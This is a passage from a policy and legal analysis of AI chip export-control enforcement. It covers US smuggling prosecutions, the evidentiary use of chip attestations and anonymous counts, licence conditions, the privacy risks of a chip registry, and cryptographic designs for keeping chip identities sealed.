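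No chip was exported, so there was none to identify, but prosecutors could still charge English and two alleged partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, because the Act covers conspiracy. Their evidence includes the certifications, the payment and text messages. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned customers in China, Zheng allegedly told him to remove the reference to China and later assured him that nobody could use mere talk as evidence.

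In the Tampa case, chips reached China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes four defendants who allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that never handled a property sale. They allegedly used fake contracts and received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Two shipments delivered 400 Nvidia A100 chips, and investigators stopped two others that contained ten supercomputers and 50 H200 chips.

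One defendant, Hon Ning Ho, faces four counts of violating the Act, matching the four shipments. Prosecutors have to prove that each shipment or attempted shipment contained controlled chips bound for China, but they don't have to account for each of the 400 A100s. They do need to identify the 50 H200s, because they are asking the court to confiscate them. But if agents have held those chips since stopping the shipment, custody records could identify them as well as serial numbers could.

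Two cases in Los Angeles depend on how exporters described their goods. Wccftech's *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China’s AI Factories* reports that ALX Solutions, a small company, sent 21 shipments abroad over 20 months, often through Singapore or Malaysia, and declared them as video cards that needed no licence. To disprove such a declaration, prosecutors have to show which chip model was in the boxes, and identifying the individual chips matters much less.

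The second Los Angeles case is newer and larger. On 1 October 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment against Greg Lui, alleging false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Lui's company sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and that $176 million moved by wire transfer.

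EconoTimes adds that in a Los Angeles prosecution, the goods were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, which did not then require licences, and the papers looked valid when the goods left. An exporter in that position commits a crime only if the goods are really meant for China and the exporter knows it. A chip recovered in China could help prove the destination, but not what the exporter knew. *Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?* (Wu, 2026) similarly argues that to charge someone over the Nvidia Blackwell chips reportedly found in a Shanghai data centre, prosecutors would have to trace the chips and find evidence tying that person to the shipment.

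Messages often supply that evidence, but using them can conflict with defendants' constitutional right to question the witnesses against them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *US v Rovirosa Order Dismissing Indictment* (2026), from a foreign-bribery case, describes a defendant's objection that prosecutors had introduced electronic messages between an associate and alleged co-conspirators instead of calling witnesses. A defendant's own messages are easier to use because the rules do not treat them as hearsay when prosecutors offer them.

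### Labels and serial numbers in Houston

The Houston case involves the same federal district, and its court filings give the fullest account of how chip identifiers featured in an investigation. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) values the smuggled chips at $160 million or more. Fox's statement accuses Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses Fanyue Gong of organising workers to relabel the chips. Gong, a former IBM engineer, owned a New York company that provided IT services to internet cafes and karaoke businesses, according to The Wire China. A third man, Alan Hsu, was on bond awaiting sentence as of the January 2026 update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

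In May 2025 an undercover BIS agent watched two workers in a New Jersey warehouse cover Nvidia labels with stickers for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not appear to exist. The agents later saw new labels on the boxes that had different serial numbers and described the contents as an "Adapter Group". One worker said the relabelling was for "export purposes" and later told investigators that Gong had hired him. In a group chat that included Gong, someone had asked for measurements so that the stickers would cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark.

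BIS took the goods. The people expecting them thought the undercover agent was a thief and offered $1 million to get the goods back, but insisted on an inspection first. Yuan allegedly supplied the names of six inspectors and agreed that the inspectors would not mention China.

Neither agent's statement matches an original serial number to a sale. The identifiers mattered mainly because people tried to hide them, which is evidence that they knew the exports were illegal. The swapped serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case are the same kind of evidence. A cooperating witness at Yuan's company also gave agents the Nvidia labels removed from 85 A100s. Investigators found records showing that a Singapore company had bought those chips from a Massachusetts retailer, but Fox does not say whether the labels led them to the records. Agents had also followed the shipment from Virginia and opened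 all 26 boxes.

Quantities and shipment numbers did more to connect the evidence. The inspectors carried an inventory listing 91 H200 baseboards (circuit boards that each hold eight chips), and BIS counted 91 in the goods it detained. O'Neill links a photograph in the group chat to the warehouse because the "shipping mark" numbers in the photograph had the same format as those on the warehouse's delivery orders. A shipping mark number identifies a consignment, so every chip in it shares the same number.

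The relabelling left a gap in BIS's evidence. Agents could not determine the part or model of 23 baseboards because the labels had been altered, and they could not classify 14 boxes of H200s without their specifications. Classification matters because a jury must find that the goods needed a licence. Agents could have filled the gap by powering up the boards and requesting attestations from the chips. A property proof showing only that each chip was a genuine H200 would also have been enough.

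Per-chip identities would not have helped resolve the dispute that delayed the trial. Hours after the Justice Department announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to vetted customers in China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to give the defence unpublished White House records on the policy. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export-control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that a Commerce Department licensing officer might have to testify that the president's comments had not changed the rules in force at the time. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June, the day the trial had been due to start.

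EconoTimes also mentions a "decision excluding key evidence" in one of five chip prosecutions, but does not name the case or give the court's reason. Hoyt's June order does not fit that description, because it concerned documents that prosecutors had to disclose rather than evidence they wanted to use. It is therefore unclear whether the excluded evidence related to chip identifiers.

### Putting a signed attestation before a jury

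Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party offering a record in court to show that the record is what the party claims. For a machine's output, a witness can do this by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify such a record in writing instead, if the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect it. The rule also allows written certification of copied data when a digital fingerprint shows that the copy is identical to the original.

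Hearsay rules restrict the use of people's out-of-court statements as evidence, but they don't cover output a machine generates on its own. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed at a set of coordinates was not hearsay. Doubts about the marker's accuracy were a question of authentication. The court would have treated a label typed by a person differently.

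If jurors need help understanding a method, an expert has to explain it. Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is probably reliable and the expert has applied it properly. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 test to machine output offered without an expert witness, if a person would have to qualify as an expert to give the same conclusion. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The public could comment until February 2026, and given the remaining steps, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

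Suppose police in Shenzhen gave BIS a seized H200, and the chip signed a random number with its device key. To use that signature against the Malaysian company, prosecutors would need several kinds of evidence:

1. A BIS technician would certify the log of the request and the reply, or testify about it.
2. Someone from Nvidia would explain how the factory puts a key into each chip and why the certificate belongs to this one.
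3. Nvidia and the server builder would supply their sales and assembly records. People wrote these, so they are hearsay, but an exception covers records that a business keeps routinely.
4. An expert would explain digital signatures and answer questions about whether someone could have copied the key.

The technician could not just send a written report concluding that the chip came from the Malaysian company. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use laboratory analysts' sworn certificates unless the defendant had a chance to question the analysts. The raw log avoids that problem because it contains no person's statement.

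The defence would probably focus mostly on whether the chip's key had been copied. It could cite Tee and Happel's warning about attackers with ion beams, but the argument is weak when prosecutors have the chip itself. It is stronger if BIS has only a reply received over the internet, because a decoy could have sent it. Prosecutors would then also have to defend the location estimate and its error rate.

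A jury that accepted all this would know that a chip sold to the Malaysian company had reached Shenzhen. It would still need evidence about who sent the chip there and whether they knew that doing so was illegal.

### Putting an anonymous count before a jury

An anonymous count is easier to admit as evidence in some ways, because prosecutors need no sales record for each chip. BIS's log would contain 9,500 different pseudonyms, and a technician could certify the log. An expert would explain why one chip cannot produce two pseudonyms, and the credential issuer would testify that it had enrolled each chip only once. A defence lawyer would surely ask about the flaws that Camenisch and colleagues found in the security proofs of earlier schemes.

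The company could check BIS's log independently. Each chip always calculates the same pseudonym from the same base name, so the company could have its chips calculate their pseudonyms again and look for any that BIS had left out. If it found 200 missing, it would have to reveal which pseudonym belonged to each of those chips to prove the error, but it could keep the others private.

With a single aggregate compliance proof, there are no codes to compare. If the company cannot produce the proof, BIS has only a record that nothing valid arrived. Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence provides for this by letting an official testify or certify that a diligent search found no public record of something, although a criminal defendant can object to a certificate and insist on a live witness.

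A valid aggregate proof for 10,000 chips shows that at least 10,000 chips answered, but an operator may fail to produce one even if all the chips are there, because some are switched off, broken or using faulty software. A jury would need to hear from someone who had inspected the building.

These difficulties matter much less when BIS seeks a fine. The formal rules of evidence do not apply at its administrative hearings, where the judge can accept any relevant evidence and decide how much weight to give it.

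### When 10,000 chips cannot be shown to be present

Suppose that by the end of the quarter, the Malaysian company has shown that 9,500 of its 10,000 chips are in Malaysia. The shortfall alone does not prove a crime, because the other 500 could be in a storeroom or with an approved buyer whose paperwork is late. The company does not have to prove its innocence; prosecutors must prove that an unlawful export or transfer took place and that it was done knowingly.

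BIS could not avoid this burden of proof by writing a rule that treats missing chips as smuggled. The Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that jury instructions may not let jurors presume a defendant's intent instead of requiring prosecutors to prove it. Jurors may still infer smuggling from 500 missing chips, especially if they have also seen evidence of a payment from Shenzhen and a message about boxes.

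If the company had told BIS that all 10,000 chips were present, prosecutors would have a charge that is easier to prove. Lying to a federal agency is itself a crime, a point O'Neill makes about false export filings. Prosecutors would have to prove that the number was false and that whoever gave it knew it was, but not where the chips had gone. If inspectors searched the site and found only 9,500 chips, they could show that the number was false without a list of serial numbers.

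A civil case depends on how the company got the chips. If it bought them before 19 November 2026, it may not have needed a licence. With no licence to breach, BIS would have to prove a forbidden export or transfer. If the company has a licence that names the end user and the site, BIS would have to show that the 500 chips had probably left that user or site. A failed count would be only a start, but together with a site visit and no explanation from the company, it might well be enough.

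The shortfall alone could be enough to decide a licence application. BIS already keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm, often because an end-use check was impossible or inconclusive. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, even though BIS has not found that it broke any rule. Since 2022, BIS has also had a policy of moving companies to the Entity List, which carries tighter restrictions, if their government blocks a check for long enough. A company that cannot account for 500 chips could expect BIS to refuse its next licence until it explained the shortfall, so in practice the burden of proof would be on the company.

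### A licence condition that requires the proof

BIS could change what it must prove in a civil case by writing the chip count into the licence. The condition might read: "By the last day of each quarter, the operator shall deliver a valid proof that at least 9,900 distinct chips under this licence are in Malaysia." Because the Act forbids failing to do what a licence requires, missing the deadline would be a violation even if every chip was in Malaysia.

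BIS would then have to prove that the condition existed, that it bound the company and that no valid proof had arrived on time. It would not have to identify any chip, or show that 500 chips had gone to China or anywhere else.

BIS would still formally bear the burden of proof, but the company would now need an explanation. If a fire had destroyed 300 chips, the company could give BIS their serial numbers and the remains. It would be choosing to identify those 300 chips because doing so helped its case. The condition would have to state which explanations BIS accepts and how long the company has to offer them, or an honest operator could break the law because of a tornado.

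The tolerance of 100 covers the 54 or so chips that would normally be offline or awaiting replacement, but it also leaves room to sell about 46 others without failing. BIS could set it much lower if it kept each count open for a week.

The condition also has to bind the right company. BIS often grants the licence to the exporter, and its regulations make the licence holder responsible for every condition that does not address someone else. If the condition did not name the Malaysian company, an American server builder could be liable for a count it could not carry out. BIS would need the Malaysian company's written acceptance, and would probably have to threaten its future supplies to make it comply.

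A fine may be too small to deter a sale. If BIS treated a missed proof as a violation with no transaction value, the maximum fine would be about $374,000, while selling 500 chips at, say, $30,000 each would bring in $15 million. BIS could argue that the relevant transaction was the original sale of 10,000 chips, which would raise the maximum to twice that sale's value, or $600 million, but the company would certainly contest that. Refusing future licences would probably deter an established company more than a fine.

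Prosecutors could also use the condition if they could prove that managers knowingly broke it. As in the smuggling cases, they would need messages or witnesses to show what the managers knew. But they could make the case without proving that any chip had reached China, which is often the hardest fact to establish from the United States.

Chip identities would matter again if prosecutors also wanted to charge the managers with smuggling. Prosecutors would then have to connect a chip seized in Shenzhen to the company's licence, through the chip's device key or a credential shared by every chip on that licence.

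## What tracking each chip reveals about its owner

A list of the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips would let BIS trace one that turned up in Shenzhen. Anyone with the list could also work out how large the company is, where it operates and when it expands, without seeing what the chips compute. Chip owners, their suppliers and some governments object to tracking partly because of this exposure. How serious it is depends on who reads the list and what they already knew.

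### What a registry discloses

The registry in the Chip Security Act would record each chip's location and current end user, and investigators would want every entry dated. These records would reveal the size of each owner's fleet and the address of each site. The dates would show when a company expanded and roughly when its chips will be due for replacement, which would help a supplier decide how hard to bargain. Sorting the records by seller would reveal the customer list of every distributor and reseller that reported its sales.

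Licences tell BIS the buyer, quantity and destination, but not what happens after delivery, such as which chips the company moved to another building, resold or scrapped. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. This would supply most of the resale history without location checks.

A state may have more to hide than a company. Suppose a Malaysian ministry buys 2,000 H200s for its own data centre. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the ministry gets 40% of that speed in practice, then in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) its chips perform

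2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Anyone who knows how many chips the ministry has can therefore calculate that it would need about a year and a half to train a model on that scale. If it is a defence ministry, a foreign government can use the same calculation to estimate military capacity.

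Outsiders can already find out some of this. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, and to map the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. CSET's *Silicon Twist* identified 97 AI chips sold to the Chinese military and seven companies that supplied it. But such research takes months and finds only buyers who have left public traces, while a registry search would take seconds and cover every owner who reported.

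### Governments, competitors and thieves

The registry would be intended for BIS to read, and a foreign company might reasonably regard that as surveillance by another country's government. The records would have uses besides enforcement. A trade negotiator who knew how many American chips a country relied on, and which companies held them, could judge how much a threat of tighter licensing would hurt.

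The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers* relays a Reuters report that US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced AI chips. Officials can limit hidden trackers to shipments they suspect, whereas a registry would also cover honest buyers.

Competitors would not normally see BIS's copy. The Export Control Reform Act exempts licensing information from public records requests unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The greater risk is that a private company handling the data has its own use for it. A reseller's customer list is one of its main assets, and Nvidia often doesn't know who the final customers are. If Nvidia ran the registry, it could identify them and sell to them directly. Using a certified third party, as CSET prefers, would remove that conflict of interest, but the third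 party would then see the customers of every chip designer.

Thieves would need to steal a chip registry only once. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, points to a history of Chinese hackers stealing data from the US government and American companies. In the best-known case, disclosed in 2015, hackers took background-check records on 21.5 million people from the government's personnel agency. Smugglers could use a stolen registry to find small owners who might sell, and military planners could use it to find other countries' government data centres. The owners would have no good remedy, since a data centre can't easily move.

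Tech Policy Press published an early version of this objection, arguing that location tracking could broadcast sensitive sites rather than protect them. "Broadcast" is too strong for a timing check, because the chip answers a few known servers. A commercial site's location is rarely secret anyway, since 10,000 H200s draw about seven megawatts before cooling, and running them requires planning permission and a large power connection. The objection is stronger for a military site, where the number of chips may be the real secret.

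### Objections from American industry

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for hardware, software and cloud companies, focuses on what foreign buyers would think. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are. But he argues that a government mandate would give the impression of growing American control, and that Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as "tracking-free". He would prefer that Congress give BIS more staff.

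Flynn calls existing foreign worries about American technology "unfounded", so his argument doesn't depend on whether tracking harms anyone. The prediction is plausible because buyers may still act on a mistaken belief. For the same reason, a more private design would help only if buyers understood and trusted it, which would be hard to achieve with an anonymous credential. Flynn also objects to a reference to "workload verification methods" in the version before the committee in March 2026, but the June text has no such reference.

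The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chipmakers, makes a similar point about trust. DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* quotes its president, John Neuffer, warning that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine confidence in American chips. He objects to a blanket mandate for on-chip mechanisms. BIS could meet the June text with audits and company assurances, so his objection applies much more to one way of carrying out the bill than to the bill itself. The bill's optional registry would still expose owners, even though it needs no new chip feature.

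Nvidia's public objection is mostly about control. Its August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and distinguishes this from optional monitoring software that customers run with their knowledge and consent. A registry could not switch off a chip, so most of the post does not apply to it. Nvidia's distinction has also weakened, since it no longer leaves that software optional for foreign companies that rent out its chips.

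The post's historical example, the Clipper Chip, is more relevant. The US government promoted this encryption device in 1993, with a copy of each device's key kept so that officials could read messages, and dropped it after researchers found flaws in it. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, replies that a location check cannot read anybody's data and needs no new hardware. That is right, and it answers the worry about officials reading data, but a registry would still gather sensitive records about many users in one place, as the Clipper scheme did.

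The group goes too far when it claims that the bill forbids kill switches, which the bill merely does not require.

### China's questions about the H20

The most prominent objection from a buyer's government came before any tracking law existed. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on chip sales to China. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking, as well as unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia could already track, locate and disable its chips remotely. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator relied on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

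Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. It then published its "No Backdoors" post in English and Chinese (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

The regulator's accusation combined two claims, one about remote shutdown and one about location tracking. No public evidence shows that the H20 has a remote shutdown, which would give a foreign government power over Chinese computers. Location tracking, which would give that government information, is technically possible, as Nvidia has since shown with its own software. The timing suggests that security was not Beijing's only concern, because Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The worry about tracking could still be sincere, since a government that expected to fight the United States over technology would not want Washington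 to have a list of its data centres.

### Whether location data is harmless

Supporters of the bill reply that operators already collect far more revealing data. The CAIS Action Fund points out that operators record the power use and temperature of every chip, and that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. A timing check would place a chip only to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, similarly writes that a check can confirm which country a chip is in without sending any other data.

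Power readings reveal more than a rough location, but an operator usually collects them about its own machines and can decide who else sees them. It has no such choice about a report to BIS. The Malaysian company could therefore reasonably worry more about sending BIS crude data than about keeping much more detailed data in its own control room.

Combining a rough location with other facts also makes it more precise. Few sites within 80 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur could hold 10,000 H200s, so the location and the chip count together might identify the company. The precision of a timing check hardly matters if the accompanying registry contains street addresses.

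Dorsey's point about sending nothing else would need new software, because today's attestations identify the chip.

The CAIS Action Fund adds that companies would keep location data to themselves unless they had diversion or tampering to report. This could be true of the location checks, depending on the rules BIS writes, but not of the registry, because the June text lets the Commerce Secretary demand information for it from everyone in the supply chain. CSIS noted that even the original bill would have let the Secretary monitor the use of exported chips and collect data from exporters.

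### Whether tracked chips would reach more buyers

The other main reply is that tracking would help buyers. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without tracking, Washington has to block sales to risky regions or tolerate smuggling, and that tracking would let it sell more chips to trusted partners. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, three companies that develop location technology, told congressional leaders in a June 2026 letter that better verification would bring faster export approvals, access to new markets and larger contracts. Sputnik (2026) summarised the letter from an NBC News report and noted that the companies would benefit from the bill.

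So far, BIS has offered no such exchange. Proving where its chips are does not earn a Malaysian company the exemption that the November 2026 rule gives American-owned buyers. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, proposes keeping existing controls and tightening them only for less secure chips. An owner who accepted tracking would avoid the new restrictions but still face the existing ones.

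Location checks also do not reveal who owns a data centre, so they would not address one of Congress's main worries. NBC News reports that some lawmakers hesitate to allow wider sales because subsidiaries of Chinese companies might divert the chips.

The reply could still be right. Many companies would probably accept the exposure if BIS promised quicker licences to those that proved their chips were in place. But this supports verification in general rather than a registry, because companies could earn the same quicker licences with an anonymous count if BIS trusted it.

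### One owner in one building

The example of the ministry with 2,000 H200s shows that identifying chips causes only part of the exposure critics often attribute to it. The anonymous proofs that proponents offer as a cure would therefore fix only part of the problem.

Suppose the ministry's chips use anonymous credentials, and BIS receives a perfect aggregate proof that at least 2,000 distinct licensed H200s are in the building. BIS cannot tell one chip from another, but hardly anyone wants that information. BIS still knows that the ministry owns the chips, because nobody else uses the building, and it can use the total to repeat the calculation about training.

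Publishing a total for a larger group does not always hide each owner's count. If the ministry and the Malaysian company were the only owners in the country, and BIS published a national total of 12,000 chips, the company could subtract its own 10,000 and learn that the ministry had 2,000. With three owners, each could learn only the combined total of the other two. For this reason, statistical agencies commonly withhold figures that cover fewer than three firms.

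The table takes a registry held by BIS, with an address and end user for each chip, and makes one change at a time.

| What a reader could learn | Replace identities with an anonymous count per site | Record only the country | Give the data to an independent auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips an owner has | Still visible if the site has one owner | Still visible | Hidden from BIS, apart from the quantity on the licence |
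| Where the owner's sites are | Still visible | Hidden | Hidden from BIS, apart from addresses on the licence |
| Which chips the owner moved or repaired | Hidden, though site totals may change | Moves within the country hidden | Hidden from BIS |
| Who buys from a particular reseller | Hidden unless the count also names the seller | Still visible | Hidden from BIS but visible to the auditor |

Removing chip identities protects the history of individual chips and some of the links between buyers and sellers. It does little to hide fleet size or sites, which a competitor or a foreign military would most want to know. Reporting coarser locations protects sites, but it hides little else unless several owners have chips in the same country. Having an auditor hold the records instead of BIS affects all of this information, although an auditor could be hacked too, and BIS would keep the licence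 files.

Chip identifiers that stay the same can nevertheless reveal the size of a company's fleet, even without a registry or a government. If a cloud company lets its customers request attestations, a rival could rent 200 of its chips for an hour, note their identifiers, and do the same a month later. If the company had 10,000 chips and assigned them at random, about four of the second batch would be repeats, because 200 × 200 ÷ 10,000 = 4. The rival could work backwards from the number of repeats to a rough estimate of the fleet's size, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and catching a second batch. A pseudonym that changed with every rental would prevent this.

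Privacy-preserving designs often aim to protect other information. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists privacy for chip owners as an open challenge and mentions leaks of intellectual property and unauthorised access to data. A system could prevent both completely and still give BIS the ministry's address and fleet size. Limits on who holds the records and when they may look at them, including the option of keeping identities sealed, would protect the ministry better.

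### Whether buyers have changed suppliers

There seems to be no public case of a buyer switching chip suppliers because of tracking. The nearest candidate is Malaysia's government. In September 2026, Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that it was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI project intended to give the country more control over its data. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, and that nothing had been signed.

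Control over national data is close to the concern ITI describes, but it can mean many things, including who runs the cloud service and which courts can demand the files. In Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, one person familiar with the government's discussions described the choice as purely commercial. Huawei's Ascend 910C would carry its own risk, since Washington has warned that using the chip anywhere could break US export rules.

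In China, the evidence of official pressure is clearer than the evidence of what companies prefer. In August 2025, less than two weeks after the regulator questioned Nvidia, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Companies that did so were following official guidance rather than choosing freely between suppliers. Many still wanted American chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting to go to the mainland. Beijing had not approved imports on that scale.

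The lack of a documented switch is weak evidence that buyers don't mind tracking. The Chip Security Act is not yet law, and Nvidia's compulsory monitoring began only at the end of November 2026. Data centres order chips months ahead, so any reaction would take time to appear in sales. Huawei's chips are also much slower than Nvidia's, so buyers who dislike tracking might accept it while that gap lasts.

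## Keeping identities sealed until there is cause to open them

BIS wants to be able to identify a chip that turns up in Shenzhen, and the Malaysian company doesn't want to hand over a list of all 10,000 of its chips. Both can have what they want if the list exists but BIS does not hold it. Under this arrangement, called conditional identity, routine evidence is anonymous, but an agreed trigger allows someone to reveal a particular chip's identity. The trigger might be a count that stays too low for a week, a chip seized abroad or a court order.

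BIS therefore does not have to choose between naming chips and counting them during inspections, since it could count pseudonyms every quarter and ask for names only after a shortfall. The choice remains for record-keeping, because names can be revealed later only if someone links each chip to its buyer at the time of sale, so conditional identity will not satisfy a buyer who objects to any such record. It also does not hide the size or address of the company's fleet, which BIS has from the licence.

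Aarne and Petrie consider whether governments could do without such records if they relied on a proposed kind of AI chip with an extra processor that enforces rules. Governments would need no registry only if these chips were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, so that nobody had to be punished, and if ordinary chips were of no concern. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when governments first rely on the chips.

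Three designs for conditional identity differ in who can produce the names.

| Design | Who can name a chip | What BIS receives in a routine check | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's map | Nvidia | A statement that there were no exceptions | Device keys and a monitoring service, but no announced exception reports to BIS |
| A sealed list | The operator, and anyone with a copy | An auditor's result from a random sample | The cryptography, but no known use in chip exports |
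| Joint opening | Several authorities acting together | A count of pseudonyms | Anonymous attestation on some Intel processors, without opening |

### The maker holds the map

In the simplest design, Nvidia knows which chip went to which buyer and tells BIS only about problems:

1. Nvidia records the device key of each chip it sells.
2. Server builders, distributors and resellers tell Nvidia who bought each chip.
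3. The Malaysian company's chips regularly sign random numbers for Nvidia with their device keys, and Nvidia checks them off.
4. Every quarter, Nvidia sends BIS either a signed statement that there were no exceptions or the identifiers of the chips that did not answer.

In a normal quarter, BIS learns only that all 10,000 chips responded. After the company sells 500, Nvidia gives BIS those 500 identifiers and the company's name, and keeps the other 9,500 identifiers in its own files. Nvidia can identify the chips that did not respond because it knows which ones it expected. It also knows about every chip the company has moved or replaced.

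BIS needs the statement even when nothing is wrong, because otherwise it could not tell a quarter without problems from a broken system. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook similarly proposes that exporters report regularly on whether their chips still meet BIS's conditions.

Nvidia might be tempted to overlook a good customer's missing chips. BIS could test for this by asking cooperative data centres to switch off 20 chips without telling Nvidia, then checking whether all 20 appear in the next report. If Nvidia left out a random 10% of missing chips, the test would reveal at least one omission about 88% of the time. It would work less well if Nvidia protected only a few favoured customers.

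Much of the technology exists in Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service. Nvidia says a program on the customer's servers streams data to Nvidia's cloud. Chips sign evidence about their configuration, and an attestation service checks it daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects. According to Nvidia's privacy notice for the attestation service, the service also collects IP addresses, which can reveal a customer's network and rough location.

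However, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the service could list the Malaysian company's chips but not verify them cryptographically. Nvidia also has no complete record of resales, and it has not said it will report exceptions to BIS.

### The operator seals a list

The company could instead keep the list and give BIS a code that would reveal any later change to it. The code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different string. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the text or find another text that produces the same string.

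For each chip, the company writes a line with the serial number and the public key that matches the chip's device key. It adds a long random number to each line before hashing it, because serial numbers follow patterns and BIS could otherwise guess them and check the guesses against the hashes. The company then hashes the line hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 chips. This structure is a Merkle tree. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the final hash is 64 characters long. The company gives it to BIS when the chips arrive.

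At an inspection, an auditor chooses 59 positions at random from the list. For each one, the company reveals the line, its random number and the 14 other codes needed to recalculate the final code. If the result matches the code that BIS has held since delivery, the line has not been changed, and the auditor asks that chip to sign a new random number. With 500 chips missing, the auditor has a 95% chance of choosing at least one of them, the same chance that an inspector with the full list would have. But the auditor learns only 59 serial numbers, and BIS learns none unless a chip is missing.

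Aarne and Petrie argue that random inspections for tampering are generally feasible only if inspectors know which chips each owner has. With a sealed list, an auditor can learn this during the inspection, and only for the chips in the sample.

A company that already planned to sell 500 chips could leave them off the list and enter 500 others twice. The 59 lines would include both copies of a duplicate less than 2% of the time. If the list were sorted by serial number, the copies would be next to each other, and an auditor who opened each chosen line together with the next would again have a 95% chance of finding a duplicate. The exporter already handles the chips, so a more thorough solution is for it to write the list from its shipping records and send BIS the code.

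Suppose BIS also counts the chips anonymously and finds only 9,500 of the 10,000. It can then require the company to name the missing chips. The company opens those 500 lines, and the auditor samples 59 of the other 9,500 to confirm that those chips are present. BIS learns which 500 chips are missing, and the auditor sees 559 lines instead of 10,000. This does not require a response from the missing chips, because the company or the exporter recorded their names at delivery.

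But someone still has to open the list, and a licence could make refusing to do so a violation, which would put pressure on an established company. The exporter or an auditor would also need to keep a copy of the list, in case a shell company vanished after shipping its chips to China.

Merkle trees are a standard tool, used in Bitcoin among other systems, but no chip exporter appears to file such codes with BIS.

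### Several authorities open a signature together

Anonymous attestation can still allow signers to be identified if it uses a group signature scheme with opening, the procedure for revealing who signed. A single manager who could open signatures would have much the same power as Nvidia with its map. To avoid this, the manager's secret could be split between BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and an independent auditor so that any two of them can open a signature together but none can alone.

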